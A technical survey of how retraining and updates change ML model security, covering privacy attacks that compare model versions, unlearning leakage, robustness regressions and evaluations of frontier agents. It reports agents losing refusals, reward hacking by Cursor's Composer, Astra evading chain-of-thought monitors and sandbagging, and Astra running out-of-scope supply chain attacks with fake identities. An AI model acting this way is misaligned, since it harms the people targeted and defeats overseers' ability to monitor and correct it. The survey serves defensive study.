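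The best way to compare the scores depends on how the model learns. Suppose a model consists of a single estimate f and takes one training step of size η on a new record x. If the error is the squared distance between f and x, the step moves f to f − 2η(f − x), which multiplies the error on x by (1 − 2η)². With η at 0.1, the error falls to 64% of its old value, so the ratio of the error after the step to the error before it identifies the record. If the error is the plain distance, the step reduces it by η, so the attacker should use the difference instead. In experiments on real models, neither method was always better.

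Attackers can often get access to two versions easily. An attacker can save a service's answers to a fixed list of inputs and send the same list again after the update. Phone users who put off an update keep the old model on their devices. An operator who tries a new version on a small group first has both versions in service at once, so an attacker may need only two accounts.

### Recovering the new data

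An attacker may be able to learn about a new record without having a copy of it. In *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sends the same 100 inputs to an image classifier before and after an update and records how the confidence scores change. To interpret the changes, the attacker builds an imitation of the classifier, updates it in 10,000 different ways with known data, and trains a second model to infer the data from the score changes.

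When the update contained a single photograph from CIFAR-10, this attack identified its class 96% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also produce an approximate copy of the photograph, with about half the error of a random picture from the same class. When the update contained 100 photographs, the attack identified the most common class 29% of the time, almost three times as often as guessing. Its reconstructions were blurry, and those of one aeroplane photograph showed a vague aeroplane on a blue background.

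Salem and colleagues tested updates of at most 100 records, all new. LEAP's nightly training set is thousands of times larger and mostly unchanged from the night before, so these results have little bearing on a system like LEAP. They are more relevant to a model that learns continually from small batches.

Comparing two versions of a language model can reveal phrases from the text used to update it. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who can see the probability each version gives to every possible next token. For each token in a phrase, the attacker subtracts the old probability from the new one, then adds up the differences. To find phrases without any knowledge of the new text, the attacker builds them one token at a time and keeps those with the highest totals.

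The researchers trained one version of a model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two versions returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. A search that used only the new version didn't return it in the top 10,000 results.

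However, the attacker can't be sure that a recovered phrase is genuine. Only three of ten phrases that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues list from their searches appeared word for word in the newsgroup. The other seven mixed pieces of its text but would still reveal what people had been discussing.

Mixing private text with public text gave only limited protection. When the researchers doubled the original data with public text and retrained the model from scratch, a planted phrase still scored 3.04 out of 5. Fine-tuning on the new data generally exposed planted phrases more than retraining from scratch did. But fine-tuning again on public text and releasing only the final version cut the score from 3.27 to 0.26.

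These models were small by today's standards, with vocabularies of 10,000 or 20,000 tokens. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that membership inference often fails against large models trained on web text, because they are trained on a huge amount of data and only a few times on each piece. Some apparent successes came from comparing training texts with texts of a different kind. Fine-tuned models are much more exposed because they are usually trained on a small dataset, often in several passes. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own emails is therefore at greater risk, and anyone can download the public model to use as the old version in a comparison.

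### Who was in which update

The fact that a person's record is in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a model trains only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record is in the training set reveals their diagnosis. By comparing several versions of the model, an attacker may also learn when the record was added, and so roughly when the person fell ill.

Jagielski and colleagues tested membership inference across updates on images, shopping records and film reviews. Half of the candidate records were in the update, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a model trained on 1,000 pictures of clothes and updated with ten more, the best attack using only the new version was 52% accurate. The best attack using both versions was 79% accurate, but this fell to 70% when the update contained 320 pictures.

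The experiments also included sequences of up to ten updates. On CIFAR-10 with eight updates, the attack correctly worked out whether a photograph was in the data and, if so, which update had added it 38% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

Leakage can be worst when the operator has the most reason to retrain. When the new photographs were very different from the old ones (cars instead of aeroplanes, for example), a larger shift in the data raised the attack's accuracy from 56% to 69%. The model has to change a lot to handle unfamiliar data and ends up fitting the particular examples it was given.

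In one of these tests, the attack flagged 20% of the new records, and 98% of its flags were correct. The 98% depends on half the candidates being new records. The figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the others. If an attacker checked 100,000 people, of whom only 100 were in the update, the attack would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 400. It is a much greater threat to someone the attacker already suspects of being in the data.

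When a model updates more often, each update contains fewer new records, so an attacker can more easily isolate the effect of any one of them. But the attacker also has to query the model more often to catch the versions immediately before and after that record arrived. If ByteDance's recommendation system changes every minute, someone who checks it once a day sees the combined effect of many small updates.

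### When deletion exposes the deleted record

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to erase their data. For a trained model, this means machine unlearning, the removal of a record's influence on the model. The most thorough method is to retrain from scratch without the record, but the old and new models then differ by exactly the record the person wanted to hide.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much an attacker gains from this comparison. The attacker has a copy of the record and the confidence scores that both versions give it. The table gives the attack's AUC for ranking deleted records above ones that were never in the training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

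| Model and data | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, location check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, income records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Large neural network, photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small neural network, income records | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the original model revealed almost nothing about who was in its training data, but the deletion request exposed the person whose data was removed. The last two rows show almost no leakage. An operator therefore can't assume that deletion is safe or dangerous without testing the particular model.

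Deleting records in groups gives some protection. When ten of 5,000 records were deleted at once, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. Returning only the most likely class, with no confidence score, made the attack little better than guessing, although Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover the scores with repeated queries. Returning the top class with its score barely helped. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had more success with a similar restriction on language models, probably because listing only a few top tokens hides thousands of other probabilities, while these classifiers had at most ten classes.

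An attacker with more access may be able to reconstruct the deleted record. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) gives the extreme case of a model that reveals the sum of its data. Subtracting the new sum from the old one yields the deleted record exactly. *UnlearnShield* (2026) describes an attack that requires both versions' parameters. The attacker invents an input, simulates deleting it from the original model, and compares the resulting change in the parameters with the real one. They then adjust the input until the two changes point in nearly the same direction.

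*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes two ways to compare a large language model before and after a deletion. If the developer publishes the parameters, the attacker can download both versions. If the model is available only through an online service, the attacker can use scores saved from earlier attempts to extract data. The paper's attack targets exact unlearning, where the new model is what the developer would have got without the deleted data, so doing the deletion properly doesn't prevent the attack.

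One person's deletion request can also affect other people's privacy. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) finds that a record safe from membership inference can become vulnerable when other records are removed from the training set. An attacker could exploit this by choosing which other records to have deleted. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a single deletion had only a small effect on the remaining records, with AUCs below 0.6.

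### How privacy loss adds up

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever attack they use. The operator adds random noise during training so that the resulting model would have been almost as likely without the record. The number ε (epsilon) defines "almost". A training procedure F is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

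Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O].

At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. Most practical methods also allow the probability to exceed this limit by a very small amount, δ.

If an operator trains k versions on data that include the same record, with fresh noise each time, the record can change the probability of each version by a factor of at most e^ε. It can therefore change the probability of the whole series by at most e^(kε), so the total privacy loss is at most kε. With nightly retraining at ε = 0.1, this total reaches 3 after 30 nights, which allows a factor of about 20. After a year it is 36.5, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but it still grows with each release.

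A record's privacy loss does not accumulate if the record goes into only one training run. If Monday's update uses only Monday's records and Tuesday's uses only Tuesday's, the loss for each record stays at ε. Tuesday's update may start from Monday's model, but this adds no loss for Monday's records because that model already contains the noise. With a rolling window, a record's loss accumulates only while the record is in the window. If LEAP's operators trained with this noise and kept their 30-day window, the total loss for each record would be at most 30ε.

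Using disjoint batches of records is not enough to protect a person who uses the service every day, because that person has a record in every batch and the privacy losses add up. Replaying old records to prevent forgetting also weakens privacy, because the batches are then no longer disjoint.

The noise can also make the model much worse. In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' test, a language model's next-token accuracy fell from about 23% to 12% at ε = 5. The search no longer found the planted phrase, but the model was mostly predicting very common words.

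Jagielski and colleagues used their attacks to check how much of the leakage that differential privacy permits actually occurs. When half the candidates are in the update, the share of flags that are correct cannot exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. At ε = 1.1 this limit is 75%, and their best attack reached 63%. For models fine-tuned only on new data, the guaranteed maximum leakage was 2.0 to 3.6 times what they could demonstrate, at several values of ε. Earlier audits of single models had found ratios of 5 to 10, so an operator who updates a model has less reason to hope that real attacks will fall far short of the worst case.

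### Using an old version to attack a new one

An attacker with a copy of an old version can also search it for adversarial examples in private, with unlimited attempts, and then try the successful ones on the live version. Whether they still work depends on how much the update changed the model.

A linear classifier shows why small updates may not help. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and blocks the input if the total is above zero. Changing the input in the direction opposite to the weights lowers the total most efficiently. If an update turns the weights by an angle θ without changing their overall size, the same change to the input has cos θ times its old effect, so 98% of the effect remains after a turn of 10°.

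An alteration that was barely large enough to work on the old version might fail on the new one. But if the attacker made it 10% larger than necessary, it would keep working until the weights had turned by about 25°, assuming the unaltered input's total stayed the same. Neural networks are not linear, so the angles are only a rough guide, but light fine-tuning will probably leave many of the old weaknesses in place.

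Other kinds of attack can survive much larger changes. Cui and colleagues' P-Trojan backdoor could survive two rounds of clean fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that a deletion attack developed on logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.927 against a decision tree, compared with 0.944 for one developed on a decision tree. If a privacy attack can survive a change to a different type of model, routine retraining is unlikely to stop it. Adversarial examples may be more fragile, because they depend on the exact position of a model's decision boundaries.

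A leak of the current model is more serious, since the attacker can study the version in service. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) addresses how to protect against adversarial examples built with full knowledge of a leaked model. Deploying a new version may not be enough, especially if the operator makes it by fine-tuning the leaked one. The NCSC's "moving target" protects a system only to the extent that old attacks stop working. An operator who has both versions can measure this by building attacks on the old one and counting how many succeed against the new one.

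## Why an improved model can be less secure than the one it replaces

An update may leave a model's old weaknesses in place and may create new ones. Operators usually release a new version because it performs better on average, but it can still perform worse than the old one on particular inputs. Attackers choose what they send, so they can look for those inputs and send only those.

### Negative flips

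A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. For a test set of m inputs, where input xⱼ has the correct answer yⱼ, the negative flip rate is

NF = (1/m) × Σⱼ 1[old(xⱼ) = yⱼ and new(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ].

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the inputs on which the model got worse and divides that count by m. A positive flip is an input that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right.

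Suppose two versions of a malware detector check the same ten files.

| Files | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | right | right | no change |
| 5 and 6 | right | wrong | negative flips |
| 7, 8 and 9 | wrong | right | positive flips |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no change |

Suppose an update raises a malware detector's accuracy on ten files from 60% to 70%, but the new model misclassifies two files that the old one classified correctly. These errors are called negative flips, and their rate here is 20%. If both files are malware, criminals who kept copies can use them again without changing them. A release check that looks only at accuracy would still approve the update. The change in accuracy equals the positive flips (old errors that the new model corrects) minus the negative flips, and neither number can be worked out from the difference alone.

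A robustness negative flip is an input on which no attack was found against the old version but one succeeds against the new. The rate is

RNF = (1/m) × Σⱼ 1[old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ].

Here x′ⱼ is the most damaging altered copy of the input that testers can find against the old version, and x″ⱼ is the most damaging one they can find against the new version. The testers search again for each version, unlike an attacker who reuses old adversarial examples.

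In the malware example, suppose the old version withstands attack on files 1, 2 and 3 of the ten files, and the new version withstands it on files 1, 2, 4 and 7. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under attack, rises from 30% to 40%. File 3 is a robustness negative flip because only the old version withstands attack on it. Tests on unaltered files would miss this flip, since the new version classifies the unaltered file 3 correctly.

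The RNF rate depends on how good the search for adversarial examples is. If a weak search misses one that would have fooled the old version, the testers will blame the update for a weakness that was already there.

### Seven image classifiers

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measures these flips on seven CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist adversarial examples. The classifiers differ in design and training method and are numbered M1 to M7, from least to most robust. The paper treats every replacement of one model by another as an update, which gives 42 updates. The attacks on each model used 2,000 test images and changed each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

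Even when the new model was more robust on average, the robustness negative flip rate ranged from roughly 2% to 6%. When M5 replaced M3, the robust error (the share of images that the model got wrong under attack) fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, or by 18 images. These figures imply that M5 corrected 144 of M3's errors under attack but introduced 126 new ones.

Replacing M1 with M7 cut the robust error by 7.45 percentage points, but M7 was vulnerable on 65 images (3.25% of the images) where M1 was not.

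Every update, including those that raised accuracy, also caused ordinary negative flips. Very few images showed both kinds of flip, so an operator can't use ordinary negative flips to find where robustness got worse.

These updates replaced one independently built model with another. An operator who fine-tunes the same model every night changes it much less each time, and will probably see fewer flips per update but make many more updates. Angioni and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they expect robustness negative flips in malware and spam detection too.

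### Training the new model to keep old strengths

Yan and colleagues, who first drew attention to negative flips, proposed positive-congruent training (PCT) to reduce them. For each training example x with correct answer y, PCT adjusts the new model f to minimise

L(y, f(x)) + λ × (α + β × 1[old(x) = y]) × D(f(x), f_old(x)).

L is the ordinary training loss, which penalises wrong answers. D is half the sum of the squared differences between the old and new models' scores for each class. If the old model scores an image 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the new model scores it 3 for each, D is ½ × (1² + 2²) = 2.5.

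The remaining symbols determine how strongly PCT pulls the new model towards the old one. λ scales the overall pull, α sets its base strength on every example, and β adds to that strength on examples the old model got right. With λ and α at 1 and β at 5, the pull is six times as strong on examples the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

PCT uses only unaltered images, so nothing in its formula rewards the model for resisting attack. Angioni and colleagues therefore developed robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). For each training image, RCAT searches for the altered copy x′ that makes the following total as large as possible, then adjusts the model to make the total smaller:

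γ × L(y, f(x′)) + α × D(f(x′), f_source(x′)) + β × 1[old(x′) = y] × D(f(x′), f_old(x′)).

The γ term penalises wrong answers on the altered image, as ordinary adversarial training does. The α term keeps the model close to the source model, the improved replacement that RCAT starts from. The β term pulls the model towards the old one, but only where the old model classifies the altered image correctly. The three weights add up to 1, and γ was never above 0.1 in the settings tested, so RCAT mostly trained the model to imitate the two existing models.

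The table shows what each method did when M5 replaced M3.

| Model | Error on unaltered images | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, the old model | 14.66% | – | 41.55% | – |
| M5, with no further training | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| M5 after PCT | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| M5 after RCAT | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

On unaltered images, PCT nearly halved M5's errors and cut negative flips by almost two thirds, so an operator who tested only those images would choose it. But attacks on the PCT model succeeded on about two thirds of the images, compared with about two fifths for the model it was meant to replace. The worst result came when M5 replaced M2. PCT cut negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, but the robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

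RCAT avoids most of this damage, but it does little to fix the original problem. Angioni and colleagues tested it on the ten updates with the most robustness negative flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. Compared with swapping the models, RCAT reduced ordinary negative flips by 1 percentage point on average and robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points. When M7 replaced M6, RCAT raised robustness negative flips from 4% to 5%.

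Angioni and colleagues also prove that a penalty for regression does not slow learning in the long run. As the amount of data n grows, the gap between the trained model and the best model that meets the constraint shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the usual rate. They assume that the data come from one unchanging source and do not depend on the old model. They say that other mathematical tools could remove the second assumption. The first is harder to defend for deployed systems, since drift is usually the reason for retraining them.

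### When language models stop refusing

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken those refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this could happen even when the new training data were harmless. In that research, people chose the data. Later work has examined agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal. The agents in this work learn from their own experience, and nobody checks each example.

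*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that trained their own parameters, stored memories, collected tools or rearranged the steps of their work.

Several of the self-trained models came from a project called Absolute-Zero, in which a model alternately invents programming problems and solves them. All the self-trained models became less safe on tests with harmful requests. When the researchers repeated this training on two models for 200 steps, checking every ten, safety declined gradually. Some of the self-trained models were base models, which have not had the usual training as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter model that had received assistant training also became less safe after training on planning tasks it had generated.

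Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before its training. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Memory made one programming agent much less secure without any change to its parameters. The agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, solved software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its input, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

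Unsafe behaviour can also appear suddenly. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested the agent with only ten queries every ten rounds, but a security test at round 50 would have revealed almost nothing about how it behaved at round 60.

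Rearranging an agent's steps had a similar effect. Software searched for the arrangement that solved the most programming problems and selected one that writes three answers and combines them. With this arrangement, the refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

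The experiments with tools give weaker evidence that learning made agents less safe, because they did not compare the same agent before and after learning. They do show that agents are bad at vetting the tools they add. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools, the best model refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety raised the refusal rate to 69%.

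None of the tested remedies fully restored the earlier level of safety. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

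The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The combined version also generally scored well on prepared tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions.

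The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

The changes needed to be tested together, but that was not enough because the tests did not measure flattery, which was the problem. Small user trials could even have made the decision worse. If users reward flattery when they rate answers, they will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the trial repeats the error in the training signal.

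### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains Composer, its programming model, as often as every five hours, so it has much less time to notice a fault. If a fault took two days to become clear, as one did at OpenAI, Cursor could have released nine more versions by then.

Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions and turns users' responses into rewards. The training system then adjusts all the model's parameters. Before releasing the result, Cursor runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. Short cycles help because training works best on data the current version produced, and a slower cycle would mean learning from an older version's behaviour.

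In live comparisons, code written by an earlier model, Composer 1.5, stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The same training also produced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

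In another case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of conversations with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users, because people who want to get work done will complain. This is plausible for a model that stops writing code, but much less so for one that writes insecure code, which may work perfectly, stay in the project for years, and so count as a success. They mention no security test among the checks before release, so a security regression could go unnoticed in both testing and use.

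### Which of these are security failures

A security failure occurs when someone gains by making a system misbehave, or when the system loses a defence against such a person. By this definition, the flattery and the needless questions were behavioural faults, because they hurt users without any attacker. Shao and colleagues' agent had a security failure when it began clicking on phishing sites, because it had lost a defence.

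A behavioural fault can become a security failure once outsiders can trigger it deliberately. An agent that grants refunds to earn good ratings may only be a nuisance to its owner at first, but dishonest customers who discover the behaviour can exploit it. A very agreeable chatbot might also be easier to talk into breaking its rules, although OpenAI's account of GPT-4o contains no evidence for or against this.

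Powerful language models may also attack other people's systems, so assessors need to know how well a model resists attack, whether it stays within the limits users set, and how skilled it is at hacking. An update that improves one of these may worsen another.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Companies often publish a new model with a system card that describes its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and reports large improvements on many measures.

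| What the tests measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt injection succeeds in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Agent tries to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Agent attacks an off-limits target planted in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Agent causes harm in simulated office work, despite rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, produced the prompt injection results using 1,810 selected attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of hidden instructions that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of its former level.

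Some of the comparisons give the newer model an advantage. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, so those models will naturally do badly on it. Attacks made for Astra might reveal different weaknesses. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, and by running other tests in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. Astra also did better than the older models on those tests.

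Astra is harder to monitor than Sol in one important way. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught.

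OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. Because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. However, Astra also did better in tests that judged its actions.

### Outside tests of the same models

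The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a less favourable conclusion about Astra's conduct. Before the model's release, AISI tested it in simulations where it could carry out a supply chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the test's permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

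Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

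AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the released product would do it. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The figure also depends on skill, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. A more capable model would therefore score higher even if it were no more willing to try. However, AISI found that Astra also carried out other unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate.

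OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the planted targets in its hacking exercise does not rule out these results. The exercise had only two such targets, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the outside findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card describes them.

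AISI's earlier work is more encouraging about resistance to attack. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safety rules across a wide range of requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, covering an AISI report from December 2025, says the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried.

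Models have also become better at hacking, though unevenly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra succeeded in every vulnerability research task, compared with 85% for Sol. The score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%.

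Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

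*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists important limits of the network test. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The results still show a large difference in skill between Sol and the Astra models, but not that either Astra version could break into a well-defended company.

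Even a fair comparison can depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI found that raising the limit changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast models appear to improve. OpenAI also warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because it revises its policies, test data and grading methods, and because the older model may have changed since its card came out. To measure an update's effect, an operator needs to keep the old version and run the same tests on both versions.

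## The argument for reassessing every version, and its objections

An update can let in poisoned data, reveal private records and weaken a model that looks better on average. These risks suggest a general argument for repeating the security assessment every time a model changes:

1. The evidence from a security assessment concerns the version that the testers attacked.
2. An update can change any behaviour that matters for security.
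3. No cheap measure, such as accuracy, the size of the change in the parameters or the amount of new data, reliably limits how much security has changed.
4. Attackers can find the change and use it while the version is live.

Therefore, each version needs a new assessment.

NCSC's guidance comes close to this argument. It advises that a retrained model should be "treated as a new model" because it may give quite different results, particularly "on the edges of the old model's competence", where attackers often look for inputs. But it says only that updates "may need" tests as rigorous as those for the original release. In the 2022 edition, NCSC lets operators choose how much testing suits the system, with less for an update that affects only one copy of a model.

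An allowance like this is necessary because the four premises describe only what can happen. To conclude that an operator should reassess, we also need to know that reassessment would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. The operator of a film recommender could accept all four premises and still reasonably skip most of the tests.

### How much old evidence still counts

Related versions share strengths and weaknesses, so old test results keep some value after an update. Angioni and colleagues replaced one image classifier (M3) with another (M5), and their figures imply that attacks had the same outcome against both models on 1,730 of 2,000 images, or 86.5%. Two unrelated models with the same error rates would have agreed on about 52%. A model fine-tuned every night would probably agree with its predecessor even more often.

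M5 failed on 126 (11%) of the 1,169 images on which M3 had withstood attack, and attackers can concentrate on those 126. Old failures are also more useful to testers than old passes, because each successful attack on the old version is an exact input to try on the new one. After a pass, testers know only that they searched and found nothing, and the update may have created weaknesses where they had no reason to search.

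Old evidence also loses value with each update. Suppose every update has an independent 1% chance of creating a serious weakness. After 30 nightly updates, the chance that none has created one is 74%. With an update every five hours, that chance falls to about 24% over the same 30 days.

Another objection is that testers can collect evidence about the training process instead of a single version. A bank can change its encryption keys without reassessing the encryption method, because the method is secure with any properly generated key. Similarly, if attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against each of 50 nightly versions, they will probably succeed about 2% of the time against the next one. Such results are a good reason to test less, provided that the next update resembles the earlier ones. That condition fails if the operator changes the process, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings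 to GPT-4o's reward signals, or if an attacker changes the data. Testers can therefore rely on earlier results for a new version only if they also have some reason to think that the update changed little.

### Updates that cannot change everything

Some updates can affect only a known part of a model's behaviour. If an operator adds one example to a k-nearest-neighbours model, the answer can change only for inputs that are closer to the new example than to their current kth neighbour. Adding an address to a list of blocked senders may make a spam filter block more mail, but it can't make the filter accept anything it used to block.

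eBPF, a mechanism for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already uses this idea (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*). Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. An operator could similarly define a narrow type of update, prove that it leaves certain behaviour unchanged, and let such updates through with fewer tests.

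However, an update that changes few parameters may still affect every answer. Low-rank adaptation trains few parameters, but the model uses them for every input. Saved memories change no parameters, yet they made Shao and colleagues' programming agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Even a confined update may be all an attacker needs. One new example in a k-nearest-neighbours model could let a particular malicious file through, and one new blocking rule could hide a competitor's bid. It is sensible to assume that ordinary retraining and fine-tuning can change any behaviour, because they adjust parameters that many answers share, but this is not true of every update. An operator who claims that an update is confined should have to show it.

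### Looking for a cheap limit

Accuracy is a poor guide to security, since positive-congruent training made image classifiers more accurate and much easier to attack.

The size of a change in the parameters is an unreliable guide to how much a system's decisions will change. A linear classifier might block an input if its weighted total is above zero. Doubling every weight is a huge change, but every decision stays the same because no total crosses zero. If an input has 10,000 features that all equal 1, adding just 0.001 to each weight raises its total by 10, which could easily reverse the decision. The amount of new data is also an unreliable guide, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed.

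A more promising approach is to run both versions on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. This measures behaviour directly, but only on the inputs tested. If the versions disagree on 0.1% of ordinary traffic, an attacker can send only inputs from that 0.1%. A backdoor adds nothing to the count if its trigger never appears in the sample. Testers could attack both versions and compare the results, but they would then be doing much of the security assessment that the quick count was meant to replace.

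For some models, it is possible to calculate a reliable limit on the effect of an update with little computation. An update to a linear classifier can change an input's total by at most the length of the weight-change vector times the length of the input vector. If these lengths are 0.05 and 10, the total can move by at most 0.5, so a file that the old version blocked with a total of 0.8 stays blocked. In a deep network, each layer can magnify the change, so simple limits like this are usually too loose to be useful, although researchers can sometimes adapt a proof about the old version to the new one.

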